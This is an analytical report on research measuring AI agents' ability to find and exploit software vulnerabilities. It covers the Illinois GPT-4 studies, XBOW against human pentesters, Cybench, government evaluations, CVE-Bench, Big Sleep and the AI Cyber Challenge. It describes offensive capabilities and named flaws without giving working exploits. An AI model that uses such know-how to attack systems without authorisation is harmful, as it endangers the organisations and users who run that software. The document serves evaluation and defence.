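Then they took the descriptions away, and GPT-4 exploited one flaw out of 15, or 7 per cent.

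To understand the drop, Fang and colleagues counted how often the agent at least identified the right vulnerability. It identified five of the 15 (33.3 per cent) but exploited only one of them. Most of the loss therefore came from the ten flaws it never identified. Of the four it identified but failed to exploit, it must have exploited at least two when given a description, since it had failed on only two of the 15 that way. The descriptions evidently provided more than the type of flaw, perhaps the exact place or the conditions under which the attack works.

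The agent took fewer actions on average without the description (21.3) than with it (24.3), even though it had less information. When it failed, it typically listed several kinds of attack, chose one, and tried variations of it without moving on to the others. The researchers suspected this was partly because the model could handle only a limited amount of text, and suggested that a separate planner and several sub-agents might help.

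This gap between exploiting and finding is the most important result of the three studies, because the two abilities threaten different organisations. An agent that can exploit flaws only from a description mainly endangers organisations that are slow to install fixes. An agent that can also find unreported flaws endangers those that install fixes promptly too. The gap also affects how useful the agents are. A company could use the April agent to check whether a known flaw affects its systems, but a researcher hoping to earn bounties needs flaws that nobody else has reported, so the 7 per cent figure is more relevant.

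One flaw from the study shows how wide the gap can be. Alf.io, a ticket reservation system, gave away a secret key to anyone who visited a particular address. According to Rohlf, the exploit appeared to be a single web request. In April, GPT-4 exploited the flaw when given its description. In June, a team of agents tried the same software without the description and failed, because nothing on the website mentioned the address. The phone company's billing flaw is a less extreme example. Anyone can change the number of a bill once they know that it works, but somebody has to think of trying it.

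### Could the April agent have looked up the answers?

The most damaging criticism of the 87 per cent figure came within weeks. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found public exploits for 11 of the 15 flaws. They were easy to find because the US government's National Vulnerability Database linked to them, and most were only a few lines long. Since the agent could search the web, Rohlf concluded that it had probably used these exploits, and that the study showed GPT-4 working as an "intelligent scanner and crawler" rather than devising attacks.

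Rohlf also tested this explanation informally on one flaw. Given only the flaw's CVE description and no web search, GPT-4 failed. The description left out a detail that the attack needed and that the public exploits supplied. The result fits Rohlf's explanation well, though only a larger test would settle the matter.

A real attacker can search the web too, so even if GPT-4 found exploits online, the study is still evidence that an automated system could attack unpatched software. GPT-4 also exploited 13 flaws, at least two more than Rohlf found public exploits for, although Rohlf may have missed some. The other nine models exploited nothing in the same framework, so if the answers were online, finding them, adapting them and carrying them out was still too hard for every model but GPT-4.

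These replies do not show that GPT-4 could write an exploit from a description alone. Neither does the study, because Fang and colleagues do not report how often the agent opened a public exploit. The 87 per cent figure is best read as measuring how well the agent could use everything publicly known about a flaw. The objection applies less to the 7 per cent figure, since an agent that does not know which flaw it is looking for has trouble searching for its exploit.

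### June: teams of agents

In June the group tried the remedy it had suggested in April, giving the work to a team of AI agents made up of a planner, a manager and six specialists. The researchers used web vulnerabilities published after GPT-4's training data ended and made sure the agents did not look them up online. They gave the agents what they needed to use each site, such as a user account, but no description of the flaw. Zhu and colleagues later published a revised version of the study.

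In the revised paper, the team of agents using GPT-4 exploited six of 14 flaws (42 per cent) when allowed five attempts at each. Its success rate on a single attempt was 18 per cent. The April agent, when not given descriptions of the flaws, had half the team's five-attempt success rate, which means it exploited about three. MetaGPT, a general-purpose system of cooperating agents, exploited none. The open models Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 also exploited none when they replaced GPT-4 in the same team structure.

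The team was therefore clearly better than a lone agent at this task, but giving an agent a description of the flaw helped more than using a team. The April agent exploited about 11 of the 14 flaws when it was given a description and the location of each.

One flaw, in a website-management program called flusity, appeared in both the April and June sets. Without a description of the flaw, the lone agent in April would pick one kind of attack and keep to it, which the researchers identified as a weakness. The June team overcame that weakness in this case. Its manager tried two specialists in other kinds of attack, then gave the right specialist a narrower task, to look at the menus in the administrator's area. That specialist exploited the flaw on its first run.

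#### What "zero-day" meant

Every flaw tested in the June paper, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, already had an entry in the CVE catalogue. Zhu and colleagues define "zero-day" in the usual way, but they tested whether an agent could exploit a flaw unknown to that agent. The agents did not discover flaws new to the world, although the title suggests they did. Security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) made the same point in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*: "The LLMs aren't finding new vulnerabilities."

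This is a reasonable way to simulate the problem, because an agent that has never seen the catalogue entry has to search for the flaw as if the entry did not exist, and the researchers can still check its answer. But the simulation is easier than the real task. Every website had a flaw that the researchers had already exploited by hand, so there was always a flaw to find. Somebody had also already found each flaw, so the set probably leaves out the ones that are hardest to find.

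#### Why the figures changed

The first version of the paper, from June 2024, reported considerably better results than the revised one.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flaws | 15 in the text, 14 in the tables | 14 |
| Pass at 5 | 53% | 42% |
| Pass at 1 | 33.3% | 18% |
| Pass at 1 compared with a lone agent | 4.5 times as high | 4.3 times as high |
| Fall in pass at 1 without specialists | To about a quarter | To about half |

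Part of the explanation is that the researchers changed the test. They dropped two flaws, in the programs WPZest and Reportico, and added two in Dolibarr and Zabbix, both rated critical in severity. They also added a rule that they must be able to exploit every flaw by hand, and noted that some flaws cannot be reproduced once the right version of a software package is unavailable. This may be why they dropped the two earlier flaws, though they do not give this reason in the revised paper.

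The change of flaws cannot be the whole explanation, because Fang and colleagues already used a success rate of 18 per cent in the first version when they calculated the cost of an exploit, a few pages after reporting 33.3 per cent as the main result. A rate of 33.3 per cent over 15 flaws means 25 successful runs, whereas 18 per cent of the 70 runs in the revised test is about 13. The lower figure is safer to use. The comparison with a lone agent held up much better than the success rates, but the apparent benefit of the specialists shrank.

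### Small samples, withheld prompts and weak scanners

A sample of 14 or 15 flaws is small, but this affects some conclusions much more than others. A 95 per cent confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true success rates that would fit a result. GPT-4's interval in April was about 62 to 96 per cent with descriptions and about 1 to 30 per cent without them. These ranges are far apart, so the gap between exploiting flaws and finding them was very unlikely to be luck.

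The June comparison is less certain. The team's six flaws out of 14 are compatible with a true success rate of about 21 to 67 per cent, and the lone agent's three out of 14 with a rate of about 8 to 48 per cent. The count of individual runs, roughly 13 successes against three, is stronger evidence that the team helped, although the five runs at each flaw were not independent tests.

These calculations also treat the flaws as a random sample, but the researchers needed free, open-source software that they could install and flaws that they could reproduce. Rohlf pointed out that the catalogue gains thousands of entries a year and thought that the April results could mislead in large part because the chosen flaws were easy to reproduce. This seems right, because a flaw that is easy to reproduce often has clear public instructions. Zhu and colleagues accept that choosing open-source web flaws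 may have biased their own sample.

The group withheld its prompts and its agents' code. In February the researchers argued that security specialists commonly describe a method without releasing the details, and offered the prompt to other researchers on request. In April they added that OpenAI had asked them not to publish the prompts. Rohlf was unconvinced, arguing that the attacks were not new, that bad actors probably had similar tools already, and that secrecy kept useful information from defenders.

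Withholding a prompt that helps people break into websites is defensible, but this one was an important part of the result. In February, the documents and detailed prompt together raised pass at 5 from 13 to 73 per cent. In April, Fang and colleagues noted that another team's tests of language models, published at about the same time, seemed to have much worse results, and guessed that the difference was largely due to the prompt. Outsiders couldn't test that guess without the prompt. But the researchers could have answered the question about public exploits without releasing the prompt, by reporting which web pages the agent had visited.

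Some readers also doubted that the agents had worked alone. Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology, in an interview with Gregory (2024) for IBM, regarded language models as "a co-pilot for hacking" and wondered whether the April study involved no human intervention. The papers make it fairly clear that nobody steered the agents during a run, but that people chose the targets, selected the reading material, supplied accounts where necessary and judged the results.

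The comparisons with conventional tools are the weakest part of the studies. The scanners ZAP and Metasploit scored zero in both the April and June studies. But in April the researchers could not run them on several of the flaws, such as those in Python packages, and they acknowledged that neither program can exploit vulnerabilities autonomously. A score of zero was therefore close to guaranteed.

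Comparing the agents with conventional security tools, as Rohlf suggested in February, would have been fairer. Testers already had sqlmap, a program that automates SQL injection, and Burp, a commercial set of tools for testing websites. Rohlf argued that such tools could find and exploit the same kinds of flaws by trying many inputs, and that one of the 15 tasks, guessing a password, needed no intelligence at all. The group never tested either program on its own. In the revised June study, the SQL injection specialist had access to sqlmap, which may account for some of the team's success. The agents still did what the papers report, but it is hard to tell how much they added to what a tester with good software could already do.

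### What later tests did to the results

The Illinois group produced the first large check on its own earlier work. In *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) wrote that the 2024 studies had covered too few flaws and too few kinds of attack, and assembled 40 web vulnerabilities published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. All were rated critical, with a severity of at least 9 out of 10. Reproducing each flaw with a working exploit took 5 to 24 hours of human work. This time the group released the data and code, so others could repeat the tests.

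CVE-Bench also replaced reading logs with an automatic check. An agent succeeds if it achieves any one of eight outcomes, including reading protected files, changing the database, logging in as the administrator and making the site stop responding. A grader beside each vulnerable application checks for these outcomes. The agent can try the task with or without the catalogue description.

The results were much worse than those of 2024. Even with a description and five tries, the best performers, teams of agents with tools such as sqlmap, exploited only five of the 40 flaws (13 per cent). An agent from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, exploited one (2.5 per cent). According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), which collects published scores on the benchmark, the best success rate within five tries without a description was 10 per cent.

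The fall from 87 to 13 per cent suggests that the April set was unusually favourable to the agent. The severity ratings don't explain the fall, since a critical rating normally means a flaw is easy to exploit as well as harmful. Public exploits, the different agents and the stricter definition of success may each explain some of it. Zhu and colleagues did not run the April agent on the April flaws under the new rules, so the separate effects of these causes are unknown.

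CVE-Bench also complicates the main result of the April test, that descriptions of the flaws raised the number GPT-4 could exploit from one to 13. In CVE-Bench, descriptions made a difference of only one flaw in 40. On a single try, the agents did slightly worse with descriptions, at 7 per cent against 8 per cent without. Knowing what was wrong was evidently not enough to make these flaws easy to exploit.

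These low scores may not be exact. *CyberEvolver* reports that a later audit found problems with how the original benchmark judged success. Version 2.0 fixed these problems, and version 2.1.0 replaced one accepted outcome, uploading a file, with a harder one, running code on the server. Scores from different versions are therefore not strictly comparable.

The models then improved greatly. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex exploited an average of 90 per cent of the flaws in a single try, without being given descriptions or source code. The best comparable result eleven months earlier was 8 per cent. GPT-5.3-Codex's predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had scored 87 per cent. OpenAI used version 1.0 of the benchmark and ran only 34 of its 40 tasks because of technical problems. The flaws had also been public for well over a year, so the models' training data may have included information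 about some of them. Adjusting for all of this would lower the 90 per cent figure, but it would still be far above 8.

Nearly every agent failed on the vulnerabilities in CVE-Bench in early 2025, but OpenAI's security experts now consider them "relatively straightforward". The weakness at finding flaws that Fang and colleagues measured in April 2024 was therefore a limit of the models and agents of the time, not a lasting limit of language models.

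A better model did not always improve an old harness's results, however. When Zhu and colleagues put o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, into their June team, it exploited five of the 14 flaws, one fewer than GPT-4 had. The documents that had helped GPT-4 so much in 2024 hindered o3. In 30 per cent of its attempts, o3 copied their commands without adapting them to the website, and often requested pages that did not exist.

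Much of Rohlf's objection about public exploits also doesn't apply to newer work on one-day flaws. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and the model built working exploits for eight of them without human help. A patch shows how the developers corrected the code, but the model still has to work out what was wrong and how an attacker could use it. This is much closer to devising an exploit than anything in the April study.

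In April 2024, Rohlf saw "little evidence" that agents could discover or exploit complex or novel vulnerabilities. That was a fair judgement of the Illinois studies, but later models have made it out of date. In 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that the model had discovered several new flaws in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices. These were zero-days in the ordinary sense, unknown to everyone and not just to the agent. Success rates on this test were still low, and the earlier GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe flaw.

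## How did they compare with human testers?

In the Illinois studies, no people attempted the same tasks as the agents, so the results could not show whether an agent was better or worse than a professional. XBOW published a comparison with human testers on 5 August 2024. Its headline was that XBOW "now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester".

### Five testers and 104 challenges

XBOW hired several penetration-testing firms to write 104 new web challenges, according to de Moor, its founder and chief executive. Each challenge was a vulnerable application containing a hidden string, or flag, to capture. Waisman (2024), in *XBOW validation benchmarks*, says XBOW gave the firms a list of the kinds of flaw to cover and left the design to them. One of the senior testers who took part said the challenges covered almost everything, particularly the OWASP Top 10, a well-known list of web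 security risks.

The challenges had to be new because a model may have read published solutions to older ones during training. De Moor later said on the Sequoia Capital podcast *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor* that XBOW had done even better on the new set than on well-known exercises. This is some evidence that it was not reciting published solutions, although the new challenges may have been easier.

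XBOW then hired five professionals from established firms: one principal tester, one staff tester (the next rank down), two seniors and one junior. Each had 40 hours to solve as many challenges as possible. XBOW's system attempted the same challenges without human help. According to XBOW's *Boosting offensive security with AI*, the system received only a short description of each challenge and the same general instructions for every task.

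The principal tester and XBOW each solved 88 of the 104 challenges (85 per cent), and XBOW finished in 28 minutes. The staff tester solved 61 (59 per cent). All five people together solved 91 (87.5 per cent), so the other four solved only three challenges that the principal had missed.

The principal, Federico Muttis, had more than 20 years of experience and several CVEs. Muttis was "shocked" by the tie, having expected XBOW to fail some of the challenges that Muttis had solved.

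XBOW and Muttis had equal totals, but XBOW beat all five people on the easy and medium challenges. Muttis came first on the hard ones, with XBOW second. De Moor thinks hard challenges need creativity and an understanding of context that AI sometimes lacks, but also says that most real-world vulnerabilities are like the easier challenges.

### Did XBOW match a top tester?

XBOW matched the principal tester in the number of these challenges solved. Each scored 85 per cent on 104 challenges, which is consistent with a true success rate of roughly 76 to 90 per cent, so the exact tie is partly chance. XBOW's lead over the staff tester is too large to be explained by chance. The tie is harder to interpret because one person represented all top testers. A different principal might have scored ten points more or less, which would have changed the headline result.

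The time limit also affected the human scores, since 40 hours for 104 challenges is about 23 minutes each. De Moor writes that the testers "needed 40 hours", but that was the time XBOW allowed them, and Muttis might have solved more with another week. Waisman later described 85 per cent as what an experienced tester could achieve within a week, which is more accurate.

XBOW's 28 minutes are even harder to interpret, because they depend on how many copies of the system XBOW ran. Attempting the 104 challenges one after another would have left 16 seconds for each, which is hardly enough for an agent to explore a website, so the system almost certainly worked on many at once. FireCompass, a company with a competing product, reports that its own agent took roughly 19 minutes per challenge on the same set in 2026. At that speed, a single copy would need about 33 hours for all 104, not much less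 than the human testers' 40. Running many copies helps a customer who wants results the same day, but the 28 minutes don't show that XBOW worked 86 times as fast as a person.

Everyone in the experiment also knew that each challenge contained a flaw, whereas a tester on a real website has to decide when to stop looking. The flag made false positives almost impossible.

The descriptions may have helped too. XBOW says its system also works "fine" without them and gives an example much like the phone company's billing flaw. Starting from only a login page, the system got into a prescription service and found other users' prescriptions. But XBOW gives no score for the whole set without descriptions.

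XBOW was looking for customers when it commissioned the challenges, hired the testers, ran the experiment and announced the score, so it had a strong commercial interest in the result. It also used thousands of other exercises to measure and improve its system, so the system had probably been heavily tuned for this kind of task. XBOW did make all 104 challenges public in November 2024, which let outsiders judge them and try their own systems on them. But it kept its prompts and the details of its system secret, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment.

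De Moor acknowledged that the experiment took place "in a controlled setting" and said that real web applications would come next. The headline omits this caveat. The result is good evidence that a hackbot could solve practice web challenges as well as a very experienced tester working to a deadline, but much weaker evidence about how it would do in a full penetration test. Cobalt, a company that sells such tests, argues in *We Scored 99% on AI Pentesting Benchmarks* that challenges of this kind reward finding only a small part of what a tester looks for in a real web application.

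### Tests by outsiders

The informal 2023 experiment that connected GPT-4 to a Linux terminal had been much less encouraging. The researcher chose seven machines rated easy from about 300 on Hack The Box, a site with deliberately vulnerable machines, and GPT-4 broke into two. It was probably about to break into another when the researcher stopped the run by mistake, but it solved none reliably. The fastest human had broken into one of the two machines in two minutes, and public solutions existed that GPT-4 may have seen in training. Most of the site's other machines required a web browser, and the researcher ran out of time before getting one to work well for GPT-4.

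At Stanford University, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) built a more systematic test, *Cybench*. They took 40 tasks from four professional capture-the-flag competitions and rated the difficulty of each by how long the first human team had taken to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The best of eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven tasks (17.5 per cent), and GPT-4o solved five (12.5 per cent). Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes.

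These times are only a rough measure of human ability. The clock ran from the start of the competition, so it included any time a team spent on other tasks. But each time is the fastest team's, and an ordinary professional might need much longer. An agent that could solve "11-minute" tasks may therefore have been doing work that would take an average tester more than 11 minutes.

Zhang and colleagues also divided each task into smaller questions that led towards the flag. With this guidance, three tries and a more flexible terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 27.5 per cent of the tasks, including one that had taken humans just over two hours. Part of the difficulty was evidently working out which steps to take.

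The US and British governments' AI safety institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, and reported in November that it solved 32.5 per cent of Cybench within ten tries (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The UK institute also used 47 challenges of its own, which its experts rated by the skill a person would need to solve them. Within ten tries, the model solved 90 per cent of those suited to a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and 36 per cent of those suited to an apprentice with one to three years' experience.

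Some failures were hard to fix with hints. In one apprentice-level task, UK staff gave the model the correct strategy and part of the code, but it still could not write a working exploit.

In the institutes' December report, OpenAI's o1 did better than Claude on only one test, Cybench (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The model solved 45 per cent of Cybench within ten tries, including three cryptography tasks that no other model in the comparison had solved. On the UK tasks, it did no better than Claude. It solved 79 per cent at the non-expert level, and the report gives both 36 and 46 per cent for the apprentice level.

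### Why XBOW's score was so much higher

In August 2024, XBOW's system tied with a tester who had 20 years of experience. Two months later, one of the best available models failed most tasks meant for someone with three years of experience or less. The tests differed in how many attempts the AI got, what harness it used and how hard the tasks were.

The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scored higher on Cybench when it had more chances. Zhang and colleagues allowed one attempt of 15 steps, with an agent that kept only its last three steps in memory, and the model solved 17.5 per cent of the tasks. The US institute allowed 100 steps, used a different agent and fixed bugs in some of the tasks. The model then solved an average of 26.2 per cent on a single try and 32.5 per cent within ten tries, nearly double its score in the first test. The hardest task it solved had taken the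 first human team to solve it 75 minutes. De Moor does not say how many attempts XBOW's system had at each challenge.

XBOW also had a harness built for the job, whereas the institutes used a simple loop and acknowledged that other designs might do better. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports that browsers and the testing program Burp are hard for a model to operate, so XBOW made simpler tools for it. OpenAI's own tests had found GPT-5 about as good at hacking as an earlier model, o3. Inside XBOW's system, according to de Moor and Ziegler, GPT-5 broke into nearly twice as many real targets as the models XBOW had used before. They were promoting their own product, but independent work also suggests that harnesses matter.

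In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared ten professionals with several agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. GPT-5 outscored five of the ten people when it ran in ARTEMIS, the researchers' own harness. It outscored two in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and none in the agent from Cybench. But on Cybench's tasks, ARTEMIS gave GPT-5 no clear advantage: it scored 48.6 per cent with ARTEMIS and 45.9 per cent without it. Lin and colleagues had expected this, since ARTEMIS mainly helps with planning in large, complicated networks. XBOW's challenges were small and self-contained like Cybench's, so XBOW's harness may explain less of the 85 per cent than the company's later claims suggest.

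The remaining possible explanation for the gap is the difference in tasks. XBOW tested only web flaws and avoided competition challenges that it considered "brainteasers", whereas only eight of Cybench's 40 tasks were about the web and 15 were about cryptography. But subject alone cannot explain the gap, because o1 solved four of the eight web tasks, about the same share as it solved overall.

Difficulty probably matters more. Over half of Cybench's tasks took the fastest team more than 50 minutes. Muttis, working alone, solved 88 of XBOW's challenges in 40 hours, an average of one every 27 minutes, including the time he spent on failures. The two sets of times are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that XBOW's challenges were considerably easier on average. If so, a system that scored 85 per cent on XBOW's set and one that scored 45 per cent on Cybench could be fairly similar in ability.

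### The same tests in 2026

XBOW's challenges no longer separate good systems from very good ones. In 2026, FireCompass's agent solved 100 of the 104 on its first pass and the other four when it tried again. Cobalt's agents solved 103, though Cobalt had to change what they counted as winning and says the score "doesn't actually matter". Another vendor, Penetrify, reports in *Benchmark · XBOW / XBEN* that XBOW now considers the set largely solved.

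These scores are not directly comparable with XBOW's original 85 per cent. The challenges have been public since November 2024, so newer models may have seen solutions. Waisman asked developers not to train on them and included a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that helps developers find and exclude the material, but this only works if developers cooperate. Some challenges have also stopped working. In April 2026, 0sec (2026) found that 39 of the 104 no longer built because software they depended on had moved or disappeared. Anyone using the public copy has to repair those 39 first, and different repairs could make a challenge easier or harder.

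Progress on Cybench was slower at first. Late in 2025, the best score Lin and colleagues listed was 55 per cent, by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 2026, AI World reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved every task on the first attempt, though Anthropic runs only 35 of the 40 tasks because of technical constraints. Even so, the test has little left to measure. Anthropic had already called it "no longer useful for tracking capability progression" when it released an earlier model, Opus 4.6.

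The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), had to replace its tests too. No model could complete its expert-level challenges until April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of its attempts at them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. By May 2026, an updated version of the model solved all six of the institute's longest tasks on every attempt. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that each would take a human expert at least eight hours, though the institute had timed few people on them. The researcher behind the Hack The Box experiment had predicted effective and reliable hacking agents by about 2026, which looks right.

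AI also did well against professionals in Lin and colleagues' study, where the best version of ARTEMIS, which combined several models, came second overall and beat nine of the ten people. This was a harder test than XBOW's, because the network was in real use and the researchers had not planted any flaws. But the ranking depends on a scoring system that rewarded severe flaws and complex exploits. ARTEMIS had nine valid findings, fewer than two of the people, who had 13 each. Two of its 11 reports were wrong, whereas eight of the ten people made no false reports. It also struggled with programs that required a graphical interface.

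Government testers now use simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, in which an attacker has to combine many steps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run, without human help. Unlike XBOW's challenges, Zero Energy had no planted way in. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the simulation had no security team to notice an attack, and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

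## Did they find flaws in real software?

Every challenge in XBOW's comparison with human testers contained a known flaw. In 2024 several groups also tried their systems on software that people use, which might have had no flaws left to find. They reported several dozen previously unknown flaws, most of them in open-source programs. AI's share of the work varied widely, but almost all the systems could read the program's code.

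### Big Sleep and SQLite

Google's Project Zero had been working on Naptime since mid-2023, mainly to automate the search for variants of flaws already fixed. Glazunov and Brand were cautious about its test scores when they published them in June 2024. They wrote that much of the work in real research is deciding where to look and what an attacker could control. They thought such tools needed substantial progress before making a difference to a security researcher's daily work.

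Four months later, Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine. Big Sleep was a joint project with Google DeepMind. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. The flaw was a stack buffer underflow, which let the program write to memory just before the area reserved for some data. SQLite's developers fixed it in early October, on the day they received the report. The flaw had not yet appeared in an official release, so no users were at risk.

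People chose SQLite as the target, collected recent changes to its code, and threw out the trivial ones. The agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model, received a change and the developers' note on it, and had to search the current code for related mistakes. This was a much weaker hint than the catalogue descriptions in the Illinois group's April study, because nobody knew whether a related mistake existed.

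The agent worked alone. Its first test failed because it needed a component that was missing from this copy of SQLite. The agent searched the source code for a substitute, wrote another test and eventually crashed the program. Its original idea of what was wrong had been vague, and the crash exposed a slightly different bug, only loosely connected with the change it had started from. Google's researchers say this often happens to people doing the same work. After examining the crash, the agent explained the cause much better, and its summary was almost ready to send to the developers.

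Big Sleep found the vulnerability and proved that it existed, but did not produce a working attack. The copy it tested included a debugging check that stopped the program before the faulty write. Ordinary copies of SQLite lack this check, and the researchers judged that the flaw would corrupt memory in them and was probably exploitable.

SQLite's developers and Google had fuzzed the program for years without finding the flaw. One of the existing set-ups left out the component concerned, and another contained an older version of the code. The researchers then ran AFL, a well-known fuzzer, for 150 hours of processor time, and it did not find the flaw either. They acknowledge that AFL is badly suited to database queries, because most of its altered inputs are not valid queries, so its failure is only weak evidence that Big Sleep is better than fuzzing. They thought a fuzzer built specially for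 the target would probably be at least as effective as the agent.

Google's account describes one successful run. It doesn't give the number of changes the agent examined or the number of runs that found nothing, so nobody outside Google can calculate a success rate. The result shows that an agent could find a real flaw in well-tested software in 2024, but not that it could do so regularly.

### Twenty-six flaws from OSS-Fuzz

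Google's other project found more flaws, but its AI worked less independently. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source software, had helped developers fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities in eight years. In November 2024, Google announced that it had found 26 new ones with the help of a language model (Google, 2024).

A fuzzer can test only the parts of a program that its driver reaches. Google divides the work around a driver into five steps:

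1. Write a first version.
2. Correct any errors that stop it from compiling.
3. Run it briefly and fix obvious mistakes.
4. Run it for longer and find the cause of any crashes.
5. Fix the vulnerabilities.

In August 2023 the model did the first two steps. By November 2024 it could do the first four, and Google was working on the fifth. Google had also indexed the projects' code so that it could give the model the right definitions and existing tests, which made the model less likely to invent details.

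The new drivers reached code that the old ones had not, adding more than 370,000 lines of coverage across 272 projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434.

The best-known of the 26 flaws was in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses for encryption. The flaw, CVE-2024-9143, allowed a program to read or write memory outside the proper limits, which could crash an application and might let an attacker run code. Google thinks that the flaw had probably been there for two decades and that the existing human-written drivers could not have found it. OpenSSL (2024) confirmed the flaw and credited OSS-Fuzz-Gen, Google's driver-writing system, with the report.

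The OpenSSL project nevertheless rated the flaw's severity as low. The flaw affects only applications that accept an unusual form of encryption setting from untrusted sources, and the project thought few, if any, such applications existed. A person, Viktor Dukhovni, wrote the fix, and the project did not issue a special release for it. The discovery is impressive because OpenSSL is important and the flaw was old, but the flaw was minor.

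The model also wrote a driver that exposed a new flaw in cJSON, a library that handles a common data format. People had already written a driver for the function that contained the flaw. A second driver can still help because a fuzzer may run every line of a function without trying the combination of settings that makes it fail.

This was AI-assisted fuzzing rather than autonomous hacking. The OSS-Fuzz model wrote the driver and the fuzzer then found the flaws, whereas Big Sleep's model had to hypothesize where a mistake might be and devise a test for it. The OSS-Fuzz model did behave like an agent in some respects, since it corrected its driver after each failed attempt and examined the crashes afterwards, but it did not turn the flaws into attacks.

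People were also still involved. *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (Hasnain, 2024) quotes Google's plan to improve automatic triage until the company was confident about "not requiring human review". Google suspected that the results contained more flaws it had not yet identified.

The 26 flaws are roughly as many as OSS-Fuzz had found in an average week over its eight years. But they were harder to find than average, because the affected projects had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours.

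### The AI Cyber Challenge

Big Sleep's team chose SQLite partly because another AI system had just found a bug in it. That system was competing in the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year DARPA contest to build systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The contest's semifinal took place in August 2024.

DARPA (2024) ran nearly 40 systems on the same material, based on five open-source programs: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, SQLite, Jenkins and Apache Tika. The organisers had planted flaws in all five. Together, the systems found 22 of these flaws and repaired 15, and the organisers verified the results.

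DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 59 planted flaws for the semifinal, so the systems together missed nearly two-thirds of them. This combined result overstates how well individual systems did, because DARPA counted a flaw as found if any entrant found it.

Planting flaws lets testers count the ones a system misses, which no test on unmodified software can do. But flaws designed for a contest may be easier or harder to find than the mistakes programmers make by accident. The one real flaw found in the semifinal is useful for that reason, even though it earned its finders no points.

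Team Atlanta, a group led from Georgia Tech, found the flaw with a system called Atlantis. According to the team's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3*, the flaw was in SQLite's text-search code and made the program use an empty memory address and crash. SQLite's careful handling of memory prevented anything worse, and the team accepted that human researchers might consider the bug trivial.

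Atlantis worked with unusual independence. The team did not know beforehand that SQLite would be one of the targets, and nobody could help the system during the contest. One member, Hanqing Zhao, told Georgia Tech that the achievement was "entirely autonomous, without any human intervention". But Atlantis had the source code and a lot of built-in human knowledge. The team had turned its experts' habits of reading code into instructions for the models, and had combined the models with conventional program analysis.

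Atlantis then wrote and tested a repair in about 15 minutes. SQLite's developers instead wrote their own, which also added checks in two similar parts of the program. Team Atlanta points out that those checks were unnecessary, and the developers soon removed them.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven finalist teams' systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws in the 2025 final and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws.

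### XBOW's open-source targets

XBOW's system came closer to the usual idea of a hackbot because it attacked running applications and had to prove that its attacks worked. After the comparison with human testers, the company turned to open-source web software and published several results between October and December 2024.

| Software | Type of flaw | Possible effect | What XBOW's system received |
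|---|---|---|---|
| Scoold, a question-and-answer site (CVE-2024-50334) | Authentication bypass | An outsider could read or change the site's settings, including secret keys, and read files on the server | Compiled code, a one-line description and the goal of reading a hidden file |
| 2FAuth, a manager for login codes (CVE-2024-52597) | Stored cross-site scripting | An attacker could take over another user's session and reach that user's codes | A packaged copy that included the source code, and two types of flaw to look for |
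| EDDI, a framework for chatbots (CVE-2024-53844) | Path traversal | An attacker could read any file on the server | A packaged copy and the goal of reading a particular file |
| ZOO-Project, a server for geographical data (CVE-2024-53982) | Arbitrary file download | An attacker could read files on the server | The source code and a hidden file to retrieve |

Path traversal means getting outside the folder that an application is supposed to share. XBOW reported a second flaw in 2FAuth, CVE-2024-52598. XBOW's *SSRF & URI Validation Bypass in 2FAuth* describes it as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes the server send requests, possibly to systems that outsiders cannot reach.

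The developers of all four programs fixed the flaws, which is good confirmation that the flaws were real. The flaws varied in seriousness. NIST's *CVE-2024-53982 Detail* (2024) rates the ZOO-Project flaw 8.7 out of 10 (high) and places it in an example service that the software installs by default. *CVE-2024-52597* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the scripting flaw in 2FAuth 6.1 on an older version of the scale. To exploit it, an attacker would first have had to lure a user to a harmful file.

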